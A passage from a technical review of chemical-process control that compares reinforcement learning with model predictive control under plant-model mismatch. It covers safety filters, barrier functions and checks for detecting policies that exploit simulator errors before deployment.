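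Accounting for uncertainty in MPC also takes a lot of computation. *Scenario MPC* plans for several versions of the plant at once. With three possible values for each of three uncertain quantities, there are 27 versions. If the values can change at each step, there are 729 possible futures after two steps and 19,683 after three. Domain randomization accounts for uncertainty during training instead, so it adds little to the computing time of each action.

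### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison gives both methods the same model, information about its likely errors, measurements and objective, and similar tuning effort. Suppose a reactor's heat transfer varies by 10%. If engineers train a policy on the whole range but give MPC only the average value and no back-off, the policy learns to keep a margin, while MPC runs at the limit and often violates it. The policy's advantage then comes from information about the variation that MPC could also have used. The NMPC in the lutein study had this disadvantage.

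Giving MPC the plant's exact equations biases the comparison in its favor. If the reinforcement-learning policy trains on a wrong simulator or receives noisier measurements than MPC, much of its disadvantage comes from having less information.

### Four tanks and two pumps

Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MPC-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Verifiable Model-Free Control*, found that reinforcement learning did far better than model predictive control. They used a linear simulation of four connected water tanks with two pumps. In each run, the tanks' drain rates differed from the model's by up to about 5% to 20%, depending on the tank, and the pumps' effects differed by up to about 3%. Random noise also disturbed every water level at every step. Each controller was tested on the same 10,000 runs of up to 500 steps, and a run ended early if a level broke its limit.

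| Controller | Runs that broke a limit | Cost per step before the run ended | Cost with penalty for breaking limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC without uncertainty | 82.6% | 216.8 | 713.4 |
| Scenario MPC | 16.4% | 236.9 | 273.2 |
| Learned network | 1.3% | 238.9 | 241.5 |
| Learned controller built like MPC | 1.4% | 240.6 | 243.4 |

The first MPC controller had the lowest cost while its runs lasted, so cost alone would have ranked the least safe controller first.

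Both learned controllers had trained on the distribution of errors that the test used, while the first MPC controller had no information about it. Noise probably caused many of the failures as well. It had a standard deviation of about 0.3 at each step, so the largest disturbance to a level in 500 steps would typically be about 1. Some targets were close to a limit, so an MPC controller that held a level at one of these targets without a margin could break the limit even with a perfect model. Lu and colleagues did not test noise and parameter errors separately.

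Scenario MPC is a better comparison because it allowed for uncertainty, but it used only three values for each source. Tuning may also have affected the results. On the tanks without noise or errors, ordinary MPC broke a limit in 3.2% of runs when the penalty for ending a plan away from the target had a weight of 10, and in 0.4% when the weight was 100. The results with errors include only the weight of 10.

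Lu and colleagues also tried *tube MPC*, which keeps a band of possible states within the limits. It failed in at least 81.9% of runs at every width tested. They chose these widths from a short list because a band wide enough for the real disturbances might have left no feasible plan.

Results on two other simulated systems suggest that the advantage of learning depends on the task and on how well the researchers set up MPC. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, scenario and tube MPC failed in every run, but MPC that ignored uncertainty failed in 19.1%. Allowing for uncertainty should not make a controller so much worse, so the scenario and tube versions were probably a poor fit for the task. On a simple system with one input and two states, scenario MPC failed in 30.2% of runs and the learned networks in 30.2% to 31.6%.

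Scenario MPC's computing time is a practical drawback. On the tanks, it took a median of 5.2 seconds and up to about 23 seconds to compute each action, while the learned network took about a millisecond. The two ran on different hardware, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of several thousand times.

### A polyol batch with a wrong rate constant

*Reinforcement learning based optimal control of batch processes* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared reinforcement learning with nonlinear model predictive control (NMPC) on a simulated polymer reactor. One reaction-rate constant varied by up to 10% between batches. The reinforcement-learning policy trained on the whole range, while NMPC always used the average value. Both controllers received perfect measurements of the reactor's state every 20 minutes during an eight-hour batch.

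| Rate constant | Controller | Unsaturated chains (limit 0.0200 mmol/g) | Unreacted monomer (limit 2,000 ppm) | Final mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% low | NMPC | 0.0204 | 2,445 | 5,555 |
| 10% low | Policy | 0.0214 | 1,898 | 5,799 |
| Average | NMPC | 0.0200 | 1,974 | 6,956 |
| Average | Policy | 0.0192 | 1,094 | 5,809 |
| 10% high | NMPC | 0.0198 | 1,613 | 7,839 |
| 10% high | Policy | 0.0174 | 635 | 5,817 |

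When the constant was low, NMPC broke two limits on the final product and the policy broke one. NMPC also broke limits during the batch when the constant was wrong, especially the limit on how hot the reactor could become if cooling failed. The policy broke that limit only slightly, and only when the constant was low. The policy operated more safely but produced 16% less than NMPC with the average constant and 26% less with the high one.

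The policy's final mass varied by only 0.3% across the three cases, so it seems to have learned one cautious strategy for all of them. An NMPC controller with back-offs might have achieved a similar result, but Yoo and colleagues did not test one. The objectives also differed, since NMPC maximised mass within the limits, while the policy's reward counted mass only during the first 400 minutes and gave separate bonuses for meeting limits.

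### Raising the error step by step

Koryakovskiy, Kudruss and colleagues (2017), in *Benchmarking model-free and model-based optimal control*, used a fairer design, although they tested it on a simulated cart and pendulum rather than a plant. The controller had to swing the pendulum upright and balance it. They trained a policy on a frictionless model, gave NMPC the same model, and then raised the friction in the test simulation from 0 to 0.20. They measured *regret*, which is how much worse each controller performed than the best possible control at each level of friction.

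In the first test, both methods used the same wrong model and neither could adapt. NMPC with unlimited computing time had lower regret at low friction, but the policy did better once friction reached 0.09. The policy first broke the limit on the cart's position at a friction of 0.12, while NMPC stayed within it until 0.18.

In the second test, both controllers could adapt to the friction. NMPC estimated it from recent measurements, and the policy trained with it for another 10,000 five-second runs, equivalent to about 14 hours of operation. NMPC's regret then stayed almost constant as friction rose and was about a tenth of the policy's. A version of NMPC fast enough for real-time use did worse than the policy up to a friction of about 0.07 and better above that.

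The adapted policy did better than the NMPC that could not adapt once friction exceeded just 0.04, so comparing those two would have given a different answer. But the adaptive NMPC had an important advantage, because the researchers had specified friction as the unknown quantity for it.

There appears to be no published test on a chemical plant that raises the model error in steps and lets both methods adapt.

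### MPC with a perfect model

The PC-Gym benchmark is biased towards NMPC, whereas the tank and polyol tests are biased towards reinforcement learning. Bloor and colleagues gave their NMPC controller the simulator's exact equations, the true state and advance knowledge of disturbances. The reinforcement-learning policies received noisy measurements and were trained with default settings and a single random seed. The best of three learning algorithms came within 0.008 of NMPC's normalised return on the cooled reactor and within 0.002 on an extraction column. It fell short by 0.21 on the crystalliser and 0.58 on a four-tank system.

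These gaps come from imperfect learning, measurement noise and NMPC's extra information. They are not evidence about sensitivity to model error, because the policies also trained in the simulator used for the test. Bloor and colleagues present NMPC as a performance ceiling, and the results are useful for judging how close a policy can get to it.

Other comparisons fit the same pattern. Reiter and colleagues report that MPC usually performed better when the model was known, with costs up to 4% lower in two studies and 16% lower in a third. In the studies that favoured reinforcement learning because the model was poor, the researchers had not tried robust MPC. *Benchmark study of reinforcement learning in controlling and optimizing batch processes* (Zhu, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) found that the two methods performed comparably on a simulated bioreactor and a simulated polyol process, and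 that the learned policies needed less computing during operation. Its summary does not mention model error.

*Quantitative Comparison of Model-Free Reinforcement Learning and Data-Driven Model Based Optimal Control* (2022) proposes a comparison in which policies learn from process data and MPC uses models fitted to such data, so MPC does not get a perfect model. The planned benchmarks include a stirred tank, distillation, a bioprocess and polymerization. The criteria include data needs, how often each method breaks limits, and sensitivity to changes in the process and in the algorithm's settings. The abstract gives no results. Reiter and colleagues list a similar simulation study by Oh (2024), which compared linear and nonlinear MPC with three learning algorithms. They note that it was one of only two studies that used reinforcement learning's ability to take different inputs from MPC, so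 part of any difference in performance could come from the information each method received.

### Letting learning adjust MPC

Engineers can also combine the methods by letting reinforcement learning adjust an MPC controller. In the general form that Reiter and colleagues describe, the controller solves

$$\min_{x,u}\; L_\phi(x,u) \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=f_\phi(x_k,u_k),\quad h_\phi(x_k,u_k)\ge 0,$$

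starting from the current state. The adjustable numbers $\phi$ can appear in the cost $L$, the model $f$ or the limits $h$. Learning changes them to improve the results of the whole run, even if the model's predictions do not become more accurate.

In the one-setting reactor, engineers could leave the wrong profit model unchanged and let a learning algorithm adjust the upper temperature limit. MPC would always run the reactor at that limit. If the algorithm measured the plant's profit at several limits, it would settle on 92 °C, the plant's best temperature. If it calculated the profit from the wrong model, it would raise the limit to 100 °C. Combining MPC with learning corrects a model error only if the learning algorithm gets data from the plant or from a simulator without that error.

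*Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Tuning MPC Policies* (Pérez-Piñeiro and Skogestad, 2022) proposes tuning the MPC policy as an alternative to improving the model. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the results of earlier settings and uses it to choose the next one. When there are only a few numbers to adjust, it may need fewer plant runs than training a large network.

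Reiter and colleagues also describe two ways to combine a neural network with MPC. In one, the network chooses the MPC parameters for each state, but MPC still computes the final action and can enforce limits on the plant's predicted behavior. In the other, the network runs alongside MPC and corrects its actions, which can turn a safe action into an unsafe one.

A policy can also start by copying MPC, but the copy may not stay within the limits. Yoo and colleagues first trained their policy to imitate nonlinear MPC (NMPC) in 21 simulated batches. With the average rate constant, the resulting policy left 8,675 ppm of unreacted monomer, while NMPC left 1,974 ppm. The policy's figure fell to 1,094 ppm only after further training with penalties for breaking limits.

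*Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* combines a trained policy network with a proportional-integral controller. The network calculates the best action for the current measurements, and the controller keeps the actual action close to it. This can reject disturbances quickly, but if the network learned the wrong relationship from its simulator, the controller will maintain that relationship.

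The last controller in the tank results also combines the two methods. It solves an optimisation problem of the same form as linear MPC, but reinforcement learning sets the problem's parameters. It broke limits about as often as the ordinary network but had 2,700 adjustable parameters instead of 43,000. Its structure also allows some mathematical guarantees. For the system with one input and two states, Lu and colleagues proved that the controller would keep the system within its limits and bring it to its target from a region covering 92% of the area where staying within the limits is possible. The proof assumes that the system follows its linear equations, so it does not cover a plant that behaves differently.

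## Can a safety filter stop a bad action if the filter also depends on a model?

A safety filter checks each action before it reaches the plant and changes any that its model predicts could break a limit. It can catch many of a policy's mistakes, but not the ones its own model also gets wrong. A filter that reuses the training model is weakest against exploitation, because training has already favoured actions that look safe in that model.

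### How the filter chooses an action

The *predictive safety filter* that Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) describe in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* works like MPC, except that it looks for a safe plan that begins as close as possible to the policy's action. It repeats these steps:

1. Measure the state $x$ and take the policy's proposed action $u_L$.
2. Search for $N$ future actions that keep the predicted states within tightened limits and end in a *safe set*, where a simple backup controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely.
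3. Among these plans, choose the one whose first action is closest to $u_L$, and apply that action.
4. If no such plan exists, search for a shorter one that reaches the safe set when the last successful plan would have. The unused part of that plan normally provides one.
5. When the last plan runs out, switch to the backup controller.

The optimisation problem is

$$\min_{v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}} \|u_L - v_0\|$$

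subject to

$$\mu_0 = x,\quad \mu_{i+1} = f(\mu_i, v_i),\quad \mu_i \in \bar{\mathbb{X}}_i,\quad v_i \in \bar{\mathbb{U}}_i,\quad \mathcal{E}(\mu_i, v_i) \subseteq \bar{\mathcal{E}}_i,\quad \mu_N \in \bar{\mathcal{S}}_N.$$

Here, $f$ is the filter's model, $\mu_i$ is the predicted state after $i$ steps and $v_i$ is the planned action. The sets $\bar{\mathbb{X}}_i$ and $\bar{\mathbb{U}}_i$ are the tightened limits on states and actions, and $\bar{\mathcal{S}}_N$ is the tightened safe set. $\mathcal{E}$ is the range of errors the model might make at that state and action. Requiring $\mathcal{E}$ to fit inside $\bar{\mathcal{E}}_i$ keeps the plan away from states and actions where the model is too uncertain.

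The filter has to predict several steps ahead because a reactor can still be within its temperature limit when even full cooling would overcome the heat of reaction too slowly to keep it there.

Suppose a reactor is at 96 °C and its limit is 100 °C. The policy proposes 3 units of heat, and the filter's model predicts a rise of 1 °C per unit. The predicted temperature is 99 °C, so the filter allows the action. On the plant, the same heat raises the temperature by 5 °C, and the reactor reaches 101 °C. With a margin of 2 °C below the limit, the filter would have cut the heat to 2 units, and the reactor would have reached about 99.3 °C.

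The same margin fails if the reactor starts at 90 °C. The filter would then allow 8 units of heat because the model predicts 98 °C, but the plant would reach 103.3 °C. The model's error grows with the size of the action, so the margin would have to be 4 °C.

### What the proof requires

Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that, for any amount of tightening, the filter can tolerate model errors up to some size. If the errors stay below that size and the filter finds a plan at the first step, the plant stays within its limits at all times with a chosen probability. The error bound must hold with that probability for every state and action, however long the plant runs. Feedback must also be able to bring the plant back towards a planned path after a small deviation.

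The theorem does not give a value for the tolerable error. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest finding it by drawing parameters from the model's distribution, simulating the filter with each set, and reducing the permitted error until no run breaks a limit. Like domain randomization, this covers only errors that the distribution includes.

The demonstration used a simulated pendulum that had to swing up to 180° without passing 185°. The policy broke this limit without the filter, but with it learned to swing up safely in eight attempts, about 30 seconds in total. The filter intervened less often as new data improved its model.

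A filter also enforces only the limits that engineers give it. The one-setting reactor loses money at 100 °C without breaking any limit, so a filter would not prevent the loss.

### Sharing the training model

Suppose there are ten ways to run a reactor, and the plant's temperature would actually peak at 101 °C in all of them, 1 °C above the limit. A model's errors in predicting these peaks are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 °C. As in the earlier example of running up to a limit, training picks the way with the lowest predicted peak. The table gives the chance that a filter passes this unsafe choice.

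| Filter's margin | Filter with a separate, equally accurate model | Filter with the training model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 82% |
| 1 °C | 2.3% | 21% |
| 2 °C | 0.13% | 1.3% |

The two models are equally accurate, so the difference comes entirely from selecting the controller's choice with one of them. The gap widens as the number of options in training grows. With 100 ways of running the reactor and a 2 °C margin, a filter that shares the training model would pass the unsafe choice 13% of the time, while a filter with a separate model would still pass it 0.13% of the time.

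Even if a filter shares the training model, it starts every prediction from a new measurement, so its errors have only a few steps to build up. But, as with MPC, measurements do not correct a wrong prediction of an action's effect. With the imaginary surrogate that levels off at 326 K, a filter without a margin would keep allowing the warm water until the reactor exceeded 327 K. A 2 K margin would prevent this by lowering the filter's limit to 325 K, where the surrogate still has data.

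A wrong model can also make the filter harmful. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) warns that model mismatch can lead a filter to correct actions in an inconsistent direction. For example, the phosphate model with the wrong sign predicts $1 + 0.5 \times \text{dose}$. Suppose the limit is 2 mg/L and the plant would have 4 mg/L without dosing. The policy proposes 5 units, which would bring the plant to a safe 1.5 mg/L. The filter uses the wrong model, predicts 3.5 mg/L and cuts the dose to 2 units, so the plant discharges 3 mg/L.

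In *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024) tested how much model error a related design can tolerate. Their controller applies a weighted average of a policy's action and an MPC action, and relies almost entirely on MPC until the policy has learned. In simulated control of blood glucose, the controller failed only when two of the patient's parameters were at or below three-eighths of the values in the MPC model, and all the failures were caused by that inaccurate model.

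They also used a simulated stirred tank as the plant. One of its reaction rates was 10% higher than in the MPC model, and one activation energy was 5% higher. Neither MPC alone nor the combined controller failed in the first 100 runs. Three model-free learning methods, two of them designed for safety, failed in 97 to 100 of those runs on average. Training them first on the wrong model reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. Replanning from measurements can therefore keep a plant safe with a model that is not good enough to train a policy. But the comparison overstates the difference, because the policies were still taking random actions and the reactor's target was well inside its limits.

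### Separate models and measured errors

Engineers can give the filter a model that is likely to make different errors from the model used to train the policy. If the policy was trained on a surrogate, for example, the filter could use a heat balance or a model fitted to different batches. The filter's model can also be simpler, since it has to predict only the quantities with limits, and only for a short time. But if both models omit the same side reaction, the second model does not help.

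Engineers can bound a reactor's temperature without knowing the reaction rate by calculating how hot the reactor would get if all the reactant in it reacted at once. *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (Bo, Agyeman and colleagues, 2023) gives the constants for a simulated cooled reactor that must stay between 345 and 355 K. With those constants, 0.1 mol/L of reactant could heat the tank by 21 K, more than twice the width of the permitted band. A filter based on this bound would be unaffected by errors in the reaction rate but would allow almost no production.

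Another approach is to compare the filter's past predictions with plant measurements and use the largest error as the bound. If past and future errors are independent draws from the same distribution, the largest of $n$ past errors will exceed all of the next $m$ with probability $n/(n+m)$. With 99 past errors, the bound has a 99% chance of holding for one step but only a 62% chance for a 60-step run. A 99% chance for the 60-step run requires 5,940 past errors.

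This calculation also assumes that the new policy keeps the plant in conditions the data cover, but controllers tend to exploit model errors outside those conditions. A measured bound therefore works best with a rule that keeps plans close to the data, such as Wabersich and Zeilinger's condition on $\mathcal{E}$. Engineers can relax that rule as they collect data from new conditions.

A filter's bound on model error can also be smaller than errors that have already been measured. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig tested a predictive filter on a small drone. The largest model error they measured was 0.127, but they set the bound at 0.052, the average plus three standard deviations, because there were many outliers.

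### When the margins leave no safe plan

The margins in Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter grow along the plan. If a limit is scaled to 1, the predicted state $i$ steps ahead must stay below $1 - \epsilon_i$, where

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\,\frac{1 - \sqrt{\rho^i}}{1 - \sqrt{\rho}}.$$

The number $\rho$ is close to 1 when feedback removes deviations slowly. The pendulum test used $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\rho = 0.99$, so the margin was 2% of the limit at the first step and 38% at the twentieth. On a plant that is most profitable near a limit, margins this large could greatly reduce production.

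If the margins or the permitted model error are too strict, the filter may not find a plan even at the first step. Engineers then have to adjust the tightening or improve the model. The filter can also fail to find a plan later, during operation. The fallback works only while the model's errors stay within their bound, so after a larger disturbance even the shorter plan may not exist. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues avoided this by allowing the filter to break limits at a penalty. Their filter could then always produce an action, but that action was no longer guaranteed to be safe.

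*Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off between types of safety filter. Predictive filters typically allow a wider range of operation than filters based on barrier functions, but need much more computation during operation. Learned filters are easier to apply to large systems, but lose the safety guarantee and are sensitive to differences between training and deployment.

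### A supervisor for a cooled reactor

Bo and colleagues reduced the computing needed during operation by doing most of it in advance. They calculated a *control invariant set*, a set of reactor states from which some cooling action can always keep the next state inside the set. Their supervisor then has to check only one step ahead. If the predicted state is outside the set, the program immediately retrains the policy. If that fails, it takes a safe action from a table.

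They tested the supervisor in 10,000 simulated runs of 200 steps each. For the tests with disturbances, they used a smaller set that accounts for the disturbances.

| Check on each action | Disturbances | Runs that left the set |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 791 |
| Predicted next state | No | 0 |
| Predicted next state | Yes | 28 |
| Worst possible next state | Yes | 0 |

The worst-case check took about 0.2 seconds, well within the six-second control interval. Retraining also improved the policy. When Bo and colleagues later tested the retrained policy without the supervisor, it left the set in only 0.02% of runs in the case without disturbances.

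The 28 failures show that a prediction without a margin is not enough, even when the filter's equations are correct. But the disturbances came from exactly the range that the worst-case check covered. The supervisor also used the simulated plant's own equations, so the test provides no evidence about how it would handle a wrong reaction rate. The policies were also cautious. Two that were trained for profit settled far from the most profitable steady state, which was at 354.98 K, just below the limit.

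### Barrier functions

A *control barrier function* $h$ is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. If the plant follows $dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u$, the filter solves

$$\min_u \|u - u_L\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0.$$

The function $\alpha$ limits how quickly the plant may approach the edge of the safe region. For a 100 °C limit, engineers could use $h = 100 - T$ and $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$ per minute. The temperature may rise by up to 2 °C per minute at 96 °C, but only 0.5 °C per minute at 99 °C.

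Suppose the filter's model leaves out a heat source that adds 1 °C per minute. If the policy's heating command always exceeds what the filter allows, the reactor settles at 102 °C. At that temperature the filter requires cooling of 1 °C per minute, which the unmodeled heat source cancels, so the reactor stays above its limit permanently. Lowering the filter's limit to 98 °C would prevent this violation.

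*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls finding a valid function the main challenge. For example, $h = 100 - T$ is not valid if full cooling cannot stop the temperature from rising when it is near 100 °C. Even a valid filter can disrupt control. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) warn that filtering a stable controller can make the system oscillate endlessly or settle in the wrong state.

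Some methods learn the barrier from data. *Control Lyapunov-Barrier Function-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Optimal Control* fits a barrier to records of safe and unsafe process operation, and its theory allows for the network's prediction error. Few plants have many records of unsafe operation, though. Tabbara (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, trains the filter to avoid both unsafe states and states outside the data, where the filter would be unreliable. This could block many actions that exploit model errors, but it would also limit how far a policy can improve on past operation.

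### Learned constraint predictors

Pan and colleagues put the check inside the policy. For each constraint $g_j \le 0$, a network $G_j$ learns to predict the worst value that $g_j$ will reach during the rest of the batch. The controller then chooses the action with the highest estimated return $Q$ among those that the networks predict to be safe:

$$\max_u\; Q(x,u) \quad\text{subject to}\quad G_j(x,u) + b_j \le 0,$$

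where $b_j$ is a back-off tuned in simulation. The networks learn from complete simulated batches, so an action can fail the check because of a violation many steps later.

In the phycocyanin process, the back-offs reduced the amount of product only slightly. The loss was much larger in a second simulated process, a semi-batch reactor with limits of 420 K and 800 L.

| Controller for the semi-batch reactor | Batches that broke a limit | Final product |
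|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues' policy without back-offs | 44% | 680 |
| The same policy with back-offs | 9% | 532 |
| NMPC with average parameter values | 66% | 714 |

The back-offs met the target of at most 10% but cut the product by 22%. Pan and colleagues trained and tested the policy in the same simulator, so plant-model mismatch cannot explain the 44%. Random variation between batches probably explains much of it, and errors in the networks may have contributed. The search for the highest return also tends to select actions whose violations the networks underestimate, so a policy can exploit the predictor as well as the simulator.

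The method needs no model during operation, but its predictors still contain any errors in the simulator that produced their data. The same applies to filters trained in simulation. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that solves an optimisation problem whose numbers are learned instead of derived from a fitted model. In numerical tests, this filter was safer than conventional predictive filters and intervened less.

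### Filtering during training

Engineers can also run the filter during training, so that the policy learns how the filter will change its actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that this does not reduce long-run performance if the filter is perfect and permissive enough. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a policy through a learned filter, notes that a similar result does not provide a guarantee for its own controller because the learned filter is only approximate.

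Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated drone, where the maximum return was 250. They also started each filtered training run from a safe state and subtracted a penalty when the filter corrected an action.

| Training | Training steps that broke a limit | Return with the filter | Return after removing the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 82.8% | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, correction penalty of 1 | 0.22% | 214 | 31 |
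| Filter, correction penalty of 10 | 0.22% | 211 | 211 |

Filtering made training much safer and slightly improved the final return, but with the smaller penalty the policy could hardly fly without the filter. With the larger penalty, it still broke limits when the filter was removed.

A policy that relies on the filter could be dangerous on a plant. It can keep proposing too much heat, so that the filter determines how close the reactor gets to its temperature limit. The reactor then spends much of its time as hot as the filter allows, and it will exceed the limit if the filter underestimates the temperature by more than the safety margin. Penalising the policy when the filter corrects it should reduce this risk. But if the filter and the simulator use the same model, training never exposes the policy to the filter's mistakes.

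For tests on a real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained policies on varied simulators and used a simple linear model in the filter. They fitted that model to simulated flights for training, then refitted it to real flights before the tests. The best filtered policy had a return of 316 out of 375 on the real drone, compared with 264 for a policy trained without the filter or any penalty for breaking limits. Engineers could refit a plant filter's model to recent data before a new policy takes over, but those data would still come from the old controller's operating range.

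## How can exploitation be detected before the policy controls the plant?

Engineers can catch many exploited errors before a policy controls the plant, mainly by running the policy in a second model and comparing its choices with past operation. These checks cannot prove that a policy is safe, because the plant's operating records contain no outcomes for actions that nobody has taken.

### Running the policy in a second model

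Once the training model has passed the solver and balance checks, engineers can run the finished policy in a second model that was not used in training. This model needs different equations or different data. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), most work on choosing between learning algorithms before deployment builds a simulator from recorded data and runs the candidates in it. If the training model was built from the same records, both models may be wrong in the same places.

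The simplest measure is the gap between the return the training model predicts and the return the policy obtains outside that model. Spieler and Behnke made this comparison for a controller that swings up a simulated two-link pendulum, using ten test runs from each of three training runs. The learned model's predictions differed little from the returns in the original simulation, which suggests that the controller had not exploited the model. They attribute this to the short prediction horizon and constant replanning. On a harder task, a simulated running dog, an existing method overestimated returns early in training and underestimated them at the end, so the result can depend on when engineers make the comparison.

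A large gap does not prove exploitation either. The one-setting reactor shows why engineers should also run the existing controller in both models.

| Hourly profit | Training model | Second model with the side reaction | Second model that lowers every profit by 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing setting, 88 °C | 16 | 16 | −34 |
| New policy, 100 °C | 40 | −10 | −10 |

The new policy's profit falls by 50 in both second models, but only the model with the side reaction reverses the ranking of the two settings. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation as such a reversal. A reversal shows that at least one model ranks the settings wrongly, but not which one. Engineers then have to find out how the models differ above 90 °C.

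When a policy earns less return than it did in its training model, engineers also need to know where in a long run the loss arises. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) replay the run, substitute the training model's predictions at chosen steps and measure how much of the lost return is recovered. In the video game *Pong*, a policy scored 21 in its training model but 15 in a version where the screen sometimes went black. Only two of the 15 blackouts caused the lower score, and one of them occurred 64 steps before the policy lost the point. The method found both by repeatedly halving the run and discarding the parts that made no difference.

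The published procedure switches permanently to the training model once the replay departs from the recorded run. Two plant simulators almost always disagree slightly, so the switch would happen at the first substituted step. Engineers could instead use a simpler version in which they vary the step at which the training model takes over. If the return is 40 when it takes over at step 20 but 10 when it takes over at step 21, the damaging difference between the simulators is at step 20. Li and colleagues tested their method on games and simulated tasks, not on plants.

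The second model must also cover the conditions that the policy creates. *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Benard convection* (2026) compared two surrogate models of a fluid heated from below. The surrogate fitted to data from random actions could not predict the flow pattern with two circulating cells, which became important only as policies improved. The other, which learned from the actions of a policy training alongside it, was less accurate for the initial four-cell pattern but eventually produced better policies. An engineer who tested a good policy in the first surrogate might have mistaken the surrogate's error for a fault in the policy.

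### Measuring the distance from past operation

The next check is how far the policy's states and actions lie from the plant's records. Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic (2026), in *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins*, find the ten past periods whose conditions were most similar to the current ones and calculate

$$\text{score} = 0.35\,d_c + 0.65\,d_a.$$

Here $d_c$ is the average distance between the current conditions and those ten periods, and $d_a$ is the average distance between the planned actions and the actions taken in them. All quantities are first put on a common scale. A plan counts as familiar if its score is no higher than the 90th percentile of the scores for a set of past periods.

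Including the actions matters because a wrong model can predict familiar states even when the policy has left familiar conditions. In the imaginary surrogate that levels off at 326 K, for example, only the water temperature would clearly show that the policy had done so.

Distance alone is still a poor test of safety. In a replay of records from the Avedøre wastewater plant, a rule based only on distance approved 17 of 64 periods in which the plant went on to exceed the chosen limit. Simethy and colleagues also tried the rule in BSM2, a standard simulation of a whole wastewater plant. The rule chose an unsafe plan in all three groups of scenarios because the most familiar plans were aggressive cuts in oxygen. It can also reject improvements. For the one-setting reactor, it might flag 92 °C, the most profitable temperature, as well as 100 °C.

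### CCSS-IX: checking a simulator against itself

Simethy and colleagues added a second check to CCSS-IX, a successor to the simulator they built for Avedøre. The program simulates a plan as a whole, then again in segments that begin where the planned actions or outside influences change most. If one simulation stays below the limit and another exceeds it, the program withdraws its approval and reports which change caused the disagreement.

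In one low-oxygen BSM2 scenario, the nitrous oxide limit was 0.0465. The uninterrupted simulation peaked at 0.0426, so the plan looked safe. Restarting the simulation when aeration changed raised the peak to 0.0549, above the limit, and the peak in BSM2 itself was 0.0599.

Of 27 low-oxygen plans, 17 were unsafe in BSM2, and the learned simulator had classified 15 of those 17 as safe. The median saving in aeration energy was 2.4% for the safe plans and 7.0% for the unsafe ones, so a policy rewarded for saving energy would tend to choose unsafe plans.

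A larger test covered 187 unsafe plans that the simulator had approved and 653 safe ones, each 16 steps long.

| Where the program divided the simulation | Unsafe approvals caught | Safe plans blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway | 20 | 9 |
| At random points | 19 | 6 |
| At the largest changes | 93 | 16 |
| Wherever a search found the most danger | 130 | 20 |

Dividing at the largest changes caught half of the unsafe approvals with little downside. But with 24-step plans, it caught none of the 194 unsafe approvals, and the search caught only 48. The check also cannot detect a consistent error, such as a phosphate model with the wrong sign, because the model would make the same mistake in every segment. Simethy and colleagues warn that someone could evade the check by avoiding large changes, and a policy trained to pass it might learn to do the same.

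On the records from Avedøre, using both checks cut the unsafe approvals from 17 to 3 of the 64 periods. At a second Danish plant, Agtrup, they fell from 8.3% to zero. A further rule readmits unfamiliar plans whose simulations agree with each other, which raised the share of approved plans at Agtrup from 54% to 63% without any unsafe approvals. (As printed, this rule could never readmit a plan, because it requires the distance to be within the same threshold that the plan has already exceeded. The program presumably uses a different one.)

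The plant tests used recorded outcomes, so they covered only what had happened at the two plants. CCSS-IX has not influenced the operation of either plant, and the study did not train a policy on it.

### Asking for a physical explanation

If a policy still shows a gain after these checks, process engineers should try to explain it. They can split the gain into parts, such as extra conversion, lower steam use and shorter batches, and ask what physical change produces each one. For the one-setting reactor, the whole gain comes from the higher temperature. An engineer would ask why earnings should rise with every degree, with no side reactions at 100 °C, and whether anyone has measured the reaction's products at that temperature.

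An explanation for a predicted gain can be convincing and still wrong. Higher temperatures speed up most reactions, for example, so engineers may believe a gain attributed to a higher temperature even when it comes from a model error. They may also reject a real improvement because it looks strange. Lademann and colleagues note that a policy that performs well may operate equipment very differently from the familiar rules, which can make operators less willing to accept it. A gain that nobody can explain is therefore a reason to investigate or run a small trial, but it does not prove exploitation.

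### RENEW: using human judgement to repair a model

In RENEW, the repair method that Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose as an alternative to uncertainty penalties, a person compares two simulated outcomes and chooses the more realistic one. The question is not which is better, since people might prefer a robot that reaches its goal sooner by passing through a wall. If the model gives the two outcomes probabilities $p_0$ and $p_1$, the method treats the chance that a person picks the first as

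$$\frac{p_0}{p_0 + p_1}.$$

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to a realistic move and 0.6 to a move through a wall. The formula then predicts that people will choose the realistic move only 25% of the time. When they choose it, training raises the 25% by making the realistic move more likely in the model.

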